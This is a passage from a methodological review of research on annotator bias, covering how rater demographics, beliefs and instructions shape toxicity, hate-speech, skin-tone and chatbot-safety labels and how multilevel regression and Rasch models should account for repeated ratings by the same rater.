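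The null result for African American raters has a different weakness. Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether these raters judge comments about African Americans differently, but their regression compares the pools across all comments. It therefore estimates only a main effect of rater group and could miss an interaction between rater group and the group a comment is about.

Some individual comments suggest that the groups differ. All five control raters, and no African American rater, marked as toxic a sarcastic remark that someone was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist. The pattern was reversed for a comment pointing out that a killer was black and his victims white. But Goyal and colleagues picked these from the 100 comments with the widest gaps, and wide gaps also arise by chance. Across the dataset, the average toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools differed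 by at least one point on 12.4% of comments. On the four-point scale, "toxic" and "not toxic" are two points apart. If 30% of people in every pool would call a certain comment toxic and the rest would call it not toxic, two random sets of five people from the same pool would still differ by at least a point about 8% of the time.

The gaps between the pools were roughly symmetrical, as they would also be if the disagreement were due to chance. Comments with wide gaps mentioned identity more often than comments with no gap (71% against about 50%), which Goyal and colleagues take as support for using specialised pools. But this might only mean that people of every background disagree more about comments that mention identity. Comparing two halves of one pool would help settle this, and the published data include the individual ratings needed.

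Recruitment may have narrowed the differences too. A contractor gave candidates 50 screening questions, explained each wrong answer, required 75% accuracy and chose the highest scorers. The questions avoided ambiguous examples about the two target groups, but people who passed had still learned a common idea of toxicity.

Goyal and colleagues then trained one classifier on each pool's labels. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one.

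| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of hate-speech test cases | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, the source of the training comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

No pool's labels produce the best classifier on every test. The classifier trained on LGBTQ labels is best on two tests and worst on the third, while the one trained on African American labels is worst on those two and best on the third. Some of this could be random variation in training, since there is only one classifier per pool. People outside the three pools labelled the test sets, so a low score may only mean that a pool disagrees with them.

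Another test measured how well each classifier separated harmless comments containing an identity term from toxic comments without it. The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did better than the one trained on control labels for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The classifier trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer", so raters from different minority groups evidently aren't interchangeable.

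*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the interaction. The study recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight target groups. The posts were based on machine-written statements. Three members of the target group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Panels of three would often disagree by chance, so the direction of the disagreement is better evidence of a group difference than the disagreement rate. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians.

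This result only partly agrees with the earlier study by Goyal and colleagues, in which LGBTQ raters were slightly stricter than the control pool. Here, they were more lenient than outsiders on posts about their own group. The wording of the question may explain the difference. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic *to the target group*, so outsiders had to guess how other people would react and may have erred on the side of caution. Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' ratings as the gold standard, which is a decision about whose judgement should count rather than a finding.

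### Changing what raters know or think about

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, including words that outsiders often take as insults. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on a widely used set of labelled tweets. Among tweets labelled inoffensive, it flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive and 9% of those in white-aligned English. The real gap may be wider, because some of the classifier's mistakes count as correct if the raters also over-flagged the dialect.

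Sap and colleagues tested whether raters would label tweets differently if they knew more about who wrote them. They had online workers rate 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, as estimated by a program, and the researchers asked them to treat it as a clue to the writer's race. The researchers asked a third group to think about the writer's likely race. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

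| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Sap and colleagues scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, and found that three of the four reductions were significant. The effect of dialect information on workers' own sense of offence was not significant. Ratings may have fallen because workers realised that an ordinary phrase in the dialect was harmless, or because they wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. Wanting to avoid seeming prejudiced would also lower the ratings of truly offensive tweets. Three-quarters of the workers were white, so the experiment mostly measures how white raters respond.

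A more recent experiment had raters think about themselves instead of the author. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 60 raters read a short story about a local dispute and then talked to a chatbot that drew out related experiences from their own lives. A program turned each conversation into a first-person narrative, which the rater could consult while labelling ten posts about immigration, religion or gender. Another 44 raters labelled the posts without this preparation.

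The prepared raters rated the posts more harmful, averaging 3.12 on a five-point scale against 2.78 for the other raters (p = 0.029, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time). They gave higher ratings to 25 of the 30 posts. They also agreed with each other slightly less, which Munir and colleagues regard as the main evidence that raters weren't just giving the researchers what they seemed to want. That argument is weak, because raters would also agree less if they picked up on a hint to different degrees.

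In both experiments, different people received each version of the task, so we can conclude that the version affected the labels only if people were assigned at random. If they were, a few sentences of instruction or a short conversation can shift labels by more than most of the differences between Goyal and colleagues' rater pools. Researchers who compare rater groups should therefore give them all the same instructions.

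### Identity or belief?

Munir and colleagues also recruited half of their raters for direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated or belonging to a religious minority. These raters said the posts felt more relevant to their lives, but their harm ratings did not differ from the others' (p = 0.61). This is surprising, since the researchers had written the posts so that people with such experience would read them differently. Seven of the 52 people in the comparison group also reported direct experience, so the groups weren't perfectly separate. Even so, a rater's background may be a poor guide to what they believe about a particular post.

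In the first study in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing. The raters then answered questionnaires about their beliefs, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

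For the anti-Black posts, raters' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs found the posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts, but Black raters found them somewhat more offensive (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations).

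The results for African American English are less clear. Sap and colleagues expected white raters to find it more offensive than Black raters did, but the gap was only 0.14 standard deviations and not significant. Only about 83 of the raters were Black, so the confidence interval is wide (roughly −0.1 to 0.4), and the racial gap could be as large as the one for anti-Black posts. Raters with more racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as more *racist*, but the correlation was 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation.

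A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, again found no difference by raters' race in ratings of African American English. This time raters' racist beliefs had no significant link with ratings of racism, and their link with ratings of offensiveness fell just short of significance. Conservative raters rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist. Political outlook therefore seems a somewhat more reliable predictor here than racist beliefs, though neither is strong.

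Beliefs could explain why identity sometimes appears to matter. If Black raters are on average more convinced that racism is common, a comparison by race will reflect that belief, and the gap should shrink among raters who share it. The 641-rater study doesn't test this, because it relates each attribute to the ratings separately. And if Black raters hold that belief because they have experienced racism, race still affects the ratings indirectly.

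Researchers can also easily overstate how much raters' beliefs explain. One of the anti-Black posts reads, "Where is white history month?" Someone who denies that racial inequality exists will probably see little wrong with it, so the questionnaire and the rating partly measure the same opinion. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of toxicity ratings, is an extreme case. The only rater characteristics that held up across all three splits of its data were whether the rater was fine with seeing the post and whether the rater wanted it removed. Both questions come close to asking whether the post is toxic.

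Sap and colleagues also compared their raters with Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of people who scored low (0.17). The difference was just short of statistically significant, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

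### Faces and street scenes

In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether rater groups differ only on matters of opinion, using one task that invites stereotypes and another that doesn't.

In the first experiment, 98 people guessed the income of strangers from photographs of their faces and rated how warm, competent, high-status and competitive they seemed. The raters came in equal numbers from seven ethnic groups and both sexes, as did the people in the photographs. The experiment largely repeated the one in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* (Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues, 2023), which had the same number of raters but used photographs from a public dataset. The table gives partial eta squared for the income guesses, which is the share of variation that a factor accounts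 for once the other factors' contributions are set aside.

| Effect on guessed income | 2023 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's ethnicity | 0.06 (p = 0.49) | 0.14 (p = 0.04) |
| Ethnicity of the person in the photograph | 0.35 (p < 0.001) | 0.27 (p < 0.001) |
| Interaction of the two | 0.14 (p < 0.001) | 0.08 (p = 0.21) |

With seven groups this small, the figures in the first and third rows would average between 0.06 and 0.07 by chance, even if the rater's ethnicity had no effect. The 2023 study therefore found an interaction and no main effect, while the 2024 study found a main effect and no interaction. Haliburton and colleagues describe the earlier results as robust, which is true for the photograph's ethnicity. The rater's ethnicity affected perceived status in both studies, but its effect on income was not robust. Each ethnic group had only 14 raters, so neither result for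 income is secure.

The rater's sex mattered little in the 2024 study, with a small effect on perceived competence and an interaction with the sex of the person in the photograph only for competition. The more consistent finding was that raters of all backgrounds gave different ratings to people of different ethnicities, and balancing the rater pool won't remove a stereotype that all the groups share.

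For the second task, 210 workers drew boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street photographs, the kind of label that developers use to train self-driving cars. Haliburton and colleagues scored each box by dividing the area it shared with a reference box by the total area the two covered. Rater ethnicity accounted for 8% of the variation in accuracy (p = 0.01), where chance alone would give about 3%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between women and men. Human raters had also drawn the reference boxes, but the conclusions held when Haliburton and colleagues instead used boxes drawn by randomly chosen participants.

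Even a task with a nearly objective answer produced a group difference. It is hard to judge whether this difference is smaller than those in subjective tasks, because the two studies used different recruitment platforms and different kinds of scores.

Ethnicity probably doesn't change where someone sees the edge of a car. Experience, equipment, country and effort are more likely causes, but the analysis included only ethnicity and sex. Recruitment could have added to the problem. Of the people who answered the screening survey, 64% were white and 2.4% were South East Asian, yet 30 places had to be filled from each ethnic group. The search for the smaller groups would have continued long after the white places were full, and late recruits may differ from early ones. Haliburton and colleagues suggest recruiting raters of many ethnicities so that the most accurate group is always included. Testing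 each rater's accuracy would be more direct for a task like this.

Hard-to-recruit groups also end up very small. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from 12 people, including four who also wrote the paper. Three raters were African American speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the other nine did not speak the dialect. The three saw more emotion in the tweets overall, although the others saw more disgust in tweets with many features of the dialect. In a group of three, one rater who is unusually sensitive to emotion can strongly affect the result. Adding tweets would measure these three people more precisely but provide no more information about other African Americans. Dorn and colleagues accept that so small a sample can't represent a community, and call their labels "silver" instead of "gold".

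### When raters decide who belongs to a target group

A fairness audit requires knowing each item's target group, and for photographs, raters often have to supply it. Someone auditing a face detector for skin-colour bias usually has no record of each person's skin tone, so raters assign one from the pictures. Their labels then determine which group each error is counted under.

In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) studied how much skin tone labels depend on where the raters live. They photographed 19 people under varying light and used the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The sociologist Ellis Monk, who created the scale, approved a reference label for each person, so the researchers could measure how much raters differed from one another and from the reference label.

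In a pilot, dermatologists tended to judge the skin under people's clothes, as they would in a clinic, so Schumann and colleagues turned to photographers. Five photographers in India and five in the United States differed significantly on three images. The American photographers labelled one of these images 5 to 7, while the Indian photographers labelled it 3 to 5. With dozens of images tested, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance, and the main study provides much stronger evidence.

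Trained raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled the same 1,515 images, with five raters per country for each image. Raters within each country agreed closely, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But labels differed significantly between countries, both on these images and on 86,809 faces from ordinary online photographs. A company that hired raters in only one country would see the high agreement but could not detect the regional difference.

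The differences were modest. Schumann and colleagues found that the median label across all five countries was within one point of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. A one-point difference matters if it moves someone across the line an auditor draws between lighter and darker skin. Suppose a detector misses 10% of 500 darker-skinned faces and 2% of 500 lighter-skinned ones. Raters in one country place 100 of the darker-skinned people just across the line, and the detector misses 10% of those too. The apparent miss rate for lighter-skinned people rises to 20 out of 600, or 3.3%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 8 percentage points to 6.7, even though the detector's performance hasn't changed.

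Schumann and colleagues recommend ten raters per image, two from each of five regions, when the image quality is poor or unknown. They also suggest that an auditor who knows where a system will be used might hire raters from that region, who may better understand how people there perceive skin tone. Raters chosen in these two ways can label the same face differently, so an audit should report where its raters live.

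## Statistical analysis of released ratings

Recruiting several groups of raters is expensive, so researchers often look for group differences in ratings that others have already collected. To do this, they need each rater's individual labels, an ID that links labels from the same rater, and rater attributes such as age or race. Many datasets lack at least one of these.

### What datasets include and what papers report

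Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four levels of detail in released ratings. The least detailed datasets give one combined label per item. Some give the share of raters who chose each label, which shows how contested an item was but not whether the same people kept dissenting. Others list each rater's labels under an anonymous code. A few also include the raters' attributes, which analysts need to compare groups of raters.

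In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how much papers on natural language processing (NLP) report about their raters. They used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the field's main venues. On a test set of 41 papers, the model matched the agreed human coding about as closely as two human coders matched each other. The papers reported how the researchers recruited raters for 90% of tasks and how many items the raters labelled for 86%. They reported the raters' language proficiency for only 24% of tasks and any training for 19%.

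Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that age, gender and other social attributes were underreported. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech reported them somewhat more often, but not consistently. The true reporting rates are probably lower, because the survey found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms like "annotator", which favours papers that emphasise their descriptions of raters. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, cite an earlier review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which came with detailed information about raters. A paper can also report that half its raters were women without releasing data that show which labels those women gave.

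### Whose labels the majority vote matches

The simplest analysis tests whether majority labels match some groups' ratings better than others'. Prabhakaran and colleagues studied 14,071 texts that 1,481 people had labelled for sentiment, and reduced the labels to positive or not positive. They measured each rater's agreement with the majority labels using Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. White raters averaged 0.42 and Black raters 0.37 (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and political outlook were not significant.

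The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). It may also be less certain than it appears from the p-value, because the statistical test was based on about 2,390 raters, some 900 more than the dataset has. If the averages are right and only the count is wrong, correcting the count would raise the p-value for racial differences overall from 0.02 to about 0.10. A gap of this kind could also arise simply because White raters cast most of the votes.

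### Agreement within and between groups

Another approach leaves out the majority and asks whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, divide one kind of agreement by the other:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement within the group. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A similar measure, which pairs each member with a non-member, is used for agreement with outsiders. An index of 1 means that group membership makes no difference.

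DICES-350 contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and all 104 raters judged every conversation. White men had an alpha of 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with everyone else, so their index, the ratio of the two, was 1.26, the highest of any group. Asian women had the lowest index, 0.54, which means they agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another.

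Such differences can arise by chance, so Prabhakaran and colleagues ran a permutation test. They left each rater's labels unchanged but randomly shuffled the profiles of race, gender and age among the raters. They recalculated the index after each of many shuffles and counted how often it was more extreme than in the real data. Keeping each rater's 350 labels together prevents one strict rater's habit from being counted as 350 independent pieces of evidence.

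Their version is more lenient than it looks, though, because it counts extreme values only on the side where the real result lies, whichever side that is. When a group doesn't differ from the others, its result will still pass the 5% threshold about 10% of the time.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran many tests, which increases the number of false positives to expect. To limit these, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m. Results up to that rank count as significant, and on average no more than about 5% of them should be false positives. Of the DICES-350 results they highlight, only two remained significant after the correction: the index for White men, and a relatively high level of agreement between Latina women and everyone else. They conclude that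 diversity of race and gender is crucial when recruiting raters for this task, but the data included only nine White men, which is weak evidence for a recruitment policy.

Results from D3CODE, a larger dataset, are more reliable. Its 4,309 raters came from 21 countries and judged how offensive online comments were. The indices for North America (1.31), Western Europe (1.22) and sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) all remained significant after the correction.

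A group can have a high index because its raters are more careful, rather than because they have a distinct perspective. Suppose all raters are trying to detect the same thing, and careful raters' labels correlate with it at 0.5 and other raters' labels at 0.4. Two careful raters will then correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and with an outsider at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The index is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, almost the same as for White men, although the groups differ only in care. A permutation test can't distinguish greater care from a distinct perspective. The index is also unstable when agreement with outsiders is close to zero. The highest value in D3CODE, 2.2 for people over 50 in China and culturally related countries, comes from dividing 0.137 by 0.061.

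Nor does the index reveal which group is stricter. (White men, it turns out, preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by almost three to one, against about two to one overall.) Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, use two measures that together capture direction and frequency. They compare a group's labels with other raters' labels on the same posts. Let H be the number of comparisons in which the group gives the higher label, L the number in which it gives the lower one, and E the number of ties. Then:

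- intensity = (H − L) / (H + L)
- prevalence = (H + L) / (H + L + E)

If the group's label is higher in 20 comparisons, lower in 10 and equal in 70, the intensity is 0.33 and the prevalence 0.30. Multiplying them gives the net shift, 10% of comparisons. If the prevalence is 0.05, the groups rarely disagree, even when the intensity is near 1.

Giorgi and colleagues applied these measures to 135,556 hate-speech labels from 8,472 raters, who each labelled about 17 posts. They compared each rater group with all other raters on posts about each target group, and found significant differences in 900 of 1,950 combinations. Older raters tended to give higher labels than younger ones. People were only slightly more sensitive to hate against their own group. Of 29 such comparisons, 16 were significant, and the group gave higher labels than outsiders in 10 and lower labels in 6.

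The researchers then prompted a small language model, SOLAR, to label the same posts as each human rater would. The model's labels showed a significant difference in only 65 of the 1,950 combinations. In the 36 combinations where the human labels also showed one, the human and model intensities were almost uncorrelated (−0.1). Labels produced by giving this model a description of a rater were therefore a poor substitute for labels from such a person.

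Few of the 900 significant combinations may be rater-target interactions. If older raters are stricter about everything, they will differ from younger raters on posts about every target group, so one main effect can produce dozens of significant combinations. The significance test, as Giorgi and colleagues describe it, also treats each person's 17 or so labels as independent, which can make the p-values too small. They corrected for the number of tests, but that doesn't fix this problem. It probably inflates the human count much more than the model's, because each person has a stable level of strictness, while the model's labels have little in common beyond the profile in the prompt.

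### Why one rater's labels are not independent

Suppose 10 women and 10 men rate 50 comments each. That makes 1,000 ratings, but if one of the women is unusually strict, all 50 of her ratings will be high. The average for women then depends heavily on which 10 women took part.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how serious this is. It is the share of the variation in ratings, after allowing for differences between items, that comes from stable differences between raters. If each of the raters gives n ratings and there are N ratings in total, the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information about a difference between rater groups is approximately:

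N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 1,000 / 10.8, or about 93. Treating all 1,000 ratings as independent makes the margins of error too narrow by a factor of √10.8, or about 3.3.

| Raters | Ratings each | Total ratings | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 |
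| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same 20 people adds almost no information. If the correlation between ratings by the same person (ρ) is 0.2, 20 raters can't provide more information than 100 independent ratings, no matter how many items they rate.

This calculation applies to group main effects. A rater-target interaction depends on the difference between each rater's ratings of comments about women and their ratings of comments about men. A rater's general strictness affects both sets of ratings equally, so it cancels out, but any personal tendency to be stricter about one target than the other remains.

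### A regression that includes raters and items

Multilevel regression deals with repeated ratings by estimating a baseline for every rater and every item. A basic model for the rating that rater i gives to item j is:

rating(i, j) = β₀ + β₁G(i) + β₂T(j) + β₃G(i)T(j) + u(i) + v(j) + e(i, j)

Let G be 1 for women raters and 0 for men, and T be 1 for comments about women and 0 for comments about men. The first section's invented data included a "version 2", in which women marked 40% of comments about women and 20% of comments about men as toxic, and men marked 30% of both. In percentage points, the terms are:

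| Term | Meaning | Value in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Men's average on comments about men | 30 |
| β₁ | Women's average minus men's, on comments about men | −10 |
| β₂ | How much higher men rate comments about women than comments about men | 0 |
| β₃ | How much the gap between women and men changes when the comment is about women | 20 |

β₃ is the rater-target interaction. β₁ is the gap between women's and men's ratings of comments about men only, so it is not the group main effect. In version 2 it is −10, even though women and men are equally strict on average. An analyst who wants β₁ to be the average gap can code T as −½ and ½ instead of 0 and 1.

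The other terms make the model multilevel. The random intercept u(i) is how much stricter or more lenient rater i is than their group's average, and it plays the same role as severity in the Rasch models of testing research. The random intercept v(j) accounts for differences between items, so a group doesn't look strict just because it received nastier comments. The last term, e(i, j), is the remaining variation. The model assumes that the intercepts follow a bell curve and estimates how widely they vary. If the women in the sample differ a lot from one another, the margin of error for β₁ widens.

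Adding a random slope, w(i)T(j), allows the reaction to comments about women to vary by rater. Without it, the model can represent such reactions only as group effects or noise, and the margin of error for β₃ may be too narrow.

For yes-or-no labels, analysts usually model the log odds. For ordered labels such as "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe", they can assume a hidden continuous score, with two cut-off points dividing it into the three labels.

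### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, applied a model of this last kind to data from 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, including the DICES-350 data. In one conversation, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. Each person rated the conversation once, so repeated ratings don't complicate the comparison, but it is a single example that the researchers chose.

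Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference by race or gender alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White men or White women.

The South Asian result could partly reflect where raters lived. Homan and colleagues recruited raters in India and the United States for the first two rounds of data collection, but only in the United States for the third. Their model includes the round but not the country, so it can't separate the effect of being South Asian from the effect of living in India. The largest differences in the analysis were between rounds, especially between the first and the third, which used different conversations and mostly different raters.

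Results for small groups are even less certain. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" label rose from 20% on conversations that experts considered benign to 53% on extreme ones. For White raters, it rose by only 11 points. This model included a random slope for each rater's reaction to severity, which makes the estimate more trustworthy, but there were only ten Indigenous raters. Homan and colleagues also describe Indigenous raters without higher education as "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which is compatible with no difference. They also contradict themselves on age. In the results section, they report that older raters chose "safe" less often, but in the discussion they report that younger raters chose "unsafe" more often.

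A model with only the rater and conversation intercepts accounted for 59% of the variation in safety ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and round raised this to 60%. The one-point increase doesn't measure how much demographics explain, because the rater intercepts had already absorbed any group differences. The added terms account for 28% by themselves, but that includes differences between rounds, so the share due to demographics is unknown. Interactions between race and the other attributes improved the model's predictions only slightly.

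### Do the demographic effects in POPQUORN survive?

POPQUORN, a dataset that two teams have analysed with different results, is the clearest example of why rater intercepts matter. Pei and Jurgens recruited a sample of 262 Americans that matched the population by sex, age and race. Each person rated the offensiveness of 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, giving 13,036 ratings in total. Their regression included random intercepts for comments but not for raters. Black raters found comments more offensive than other groups did, people over 60 found them more offensive than middle-aged people did, and non-binary people found them less offensive than men did. Women and men did not differ significantly.

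Maximilian Maurer, Maximilian Linde and Gabriella Lapesa reanalysed these ratings in *Who and What?* and found no main effect of any rater attribute. Their main model differs from the original in several ways, but in an appendix they rerun the original type of regression and then add only rater intercepts. The table shows the estimated differences in points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Comment intercepts only | Comment and rater intercepts |
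|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian raters | 0.18 (0.04), p < 0.001 | 0.19 (0.16), p = 0.24 |
| Hispanic and Asian raters | −0.41 (0.08), p < 0.001 | −0.40 (0.28), p = 0.16 |
| White and Asian raters | −0.11 (0.04), p = 0.005 | −0.10 (0.13), p = 0.46 |
| Non-binary people and men | −0.23 (0.06), p < 0.001 | −0.23 (0.21), p = 0.29 |
| Women and men | −0.02 (0.02), p = 0.30 | −0.01 (0.07), p = 0.84 |
| Ages 25–29 and over 65 | −0.30 (0.04), p < 0.001 | −0.30 (0.16), p = 0.06 |

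The estimates hardly change, but the standard errors grow about 3.6 times and no estimate remains significant. This increase is almost exactly what the formula for repeated ratings predicts. With 50 ratings per person, a factor of 3.6 implies an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.24. The 13,036 ratings therefore contain about as much information on a group difference as 1,000 independent ratings.

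Pei and Jurgens were too confident, but the reanalysis doesn't show that the groups rate alike. The 95% interval for the gap between Black and Asian raters runs from −0.13 to 0.50 points on a five-point scale, so the true gap could be zero or half a point. Three neighbouring age bands, from 25 to 39, all have p-values between 0.06 and 0.08, and a single test across all age bands might give a clearer answer.

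Statistical significance also depends on the comparison group. The table compares each racial group with Asian raters, who were probably few in a representative sample. The same estimates imply that Black raters scored comments 0.29 points higher than White raters did. If most raters were White, as in the population, the table's standard errors suggest a standard error of only about 0.1 for this gap, which would make it statistically significant even with rater intercepts. However, a comparison chosen after seeing the results is tentative and needs follow-up.

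In the main model in *Who and What?*, which compares other racial groups with White raters, the gap between Black and White raters did not survive, meaning that its 90% credible interval includes zero. This interval is the range that, according to the model, contains the true value with 90% probability. The model estimates 455 effects at once because it includes the linguistic features of each comment and many interactions. To limit false positives, Maurer and colleagues use a horseshoe prior, a starting assumption that most effects are close to zero. The prior pulls small or uncertain estimates strongly towards zero and leaves large, certain ones almost unchanged.

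This strong shrinkage makes real but modest effects disappear. The prior suppresses effects such as a difference of 0.29 points that rests on perhaps three dozen Black raters. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is quite conservative. The lack of surviving main effects therefore does not show that there are no effects.

### Interactions and how well they replicate

Two interactions involving raters remained significant in POPQUORN. Hateful words in a comment raised scores more the older the rater was, and women and men reacted differently to comments that named particular people. In a second dataset, the hate-speech labels that Giorgi and colleagues also used, Maurer and colleagues again found that no main effect of rater attributes remained significant, but the effect of age depended on politics. Older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but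 higher ratings among liberals.

One surviving interaction probably arose by chance from which raters received which comments. Hindu raters seemed to give lower ratings to comments full of slang, misspellings and foreign scripts, but Maurer and colleagues found that an unusual number of Hindu raters had happened to receive those comments.

The other interactions may also be less certain than they appear, because the model has no random slopes. If a few older raters react strongly to swearing, each does so in comment after comment, and their personal reactions can appear in the model as an effect of age. Rater intercepts fix the same problem for main effects. Maurer and colleagues considered random slopes but found the computation impractical, since their models had already taken 58 days to run.

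To check whether effects recur among new raters, they randomly split the D3CODE raters into two halves with similar demographics, who had rated the same comments, and fitted the model to each half. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both. The only rater attribute that survived on its own in both halves was a moral attitude, the importance a person places on protecting vulnerable people from harm. An interaction between being Egyptian and the number of abusive words in a comment survived in only one half.

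Counting an effect only if it passes a cut-off produces mismatches between the halves even when every effect is real, so the mismatches may not be a sign of variation within groups, which is how Maurer and colleagues interpret them. If each half has a two-thirds chance of detecting any given effect, both halves will detect it 4/9 of the time and at least one will detect it 8/9 of the time. Half of the effects found would then appear in both halves, which is what happened. Comparing the sizes of the estimates would be more informative than counting the effects that pass the cut-off.

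### How many raters are enough?

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied how repeated ratings affect how much data researchers need. They simulated comparisons between two AI models, one that matched human ratings and one with 30% of its responses changed at random. To simulate new human data, they resampled real ratings with or without tracking which rater gave which labels. On a dataset of toxic comments, they needed 500 ratings to detect a significant difference in accuracy when they ignored raters' identities and 2,500 when they tracked them. For a measure that compares the full spread of labels, the number rose from 500 to 1,000. They recommend that developers collect more ratings per item.

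These figures are for comparing models, so they can't be used as targets for comparing rater groups. A group comparison depends on the number of people in each group, so ten ratings per item help little if the same ten people rate every item. Homan and colleagues' advice is better suited to comparing groups. When money is short, they recommend recruiting more people and having each person rate fewer items.

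A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level if the true difference is about 2.8 times the standard error. In POPQUORN, a model with rater intercepts gave a standard error of 0.07 for the difference between women and men, so a study of this size can reliably detect a gap of about 0.2 points. For Black and Asian raters, the gap would have to be about 0.45 points, more than twice what Pei and Jurgens estimated. Halving these thresholds would take about four times as many people in each group. Giving the existing raters more comments would lower the thresholds by 3% at most.

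## Rating-scale models that separate severity from group-specific leaning

Exam boards have dealt with strict and lenient raters for decades, because an examinee's grade can depend on who marks the essay. Their standard tool, the many-facet Rasch model, estimates a baseline for each rater, as the multilevel regression in the previous section does. It also handles several questions about each item and answers on a graded scale. Researchers can extend it to test whether a rater's severity changes with the target group.

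### One scale for items, questions and raters

The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) includes an example from a German language exam that supports modelling severity directly. Two raters marked the same 21 essays on a four-level scale and gave the same level to only five. In the other 16 cases, the same rater always gave the higher level, and the two largely agreed on which essays were better (their marks had a correlation of 0.66). Most of their disagreement therefore came from a difference in severity rather than carelessness.

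The model gets its name from Georg Rasch, whose original version had two facets, examinees and test questions. A facet is anything that affects ratings systematically. John Linacre extended the model in 1989 to cover further facets, such as raters. For hate speech, the facets are comments, questions and raters, and the model is:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − τ(k)

- P(k) is the probability that rater j gives answer k to question i about comment n. P(k − 1) is the probability of the next lower answer. Higher answers mean more hateful.
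- θ(n) is the comment's level, here its hatefulness.
- δ(i) is the question's difficulty, meaning how hateful a comment must be before raters give high answers. A question about genocide is more difficult than one about disrespect.
- α(j) is the rater's severity. High severity again means being *less* likely to see hate.
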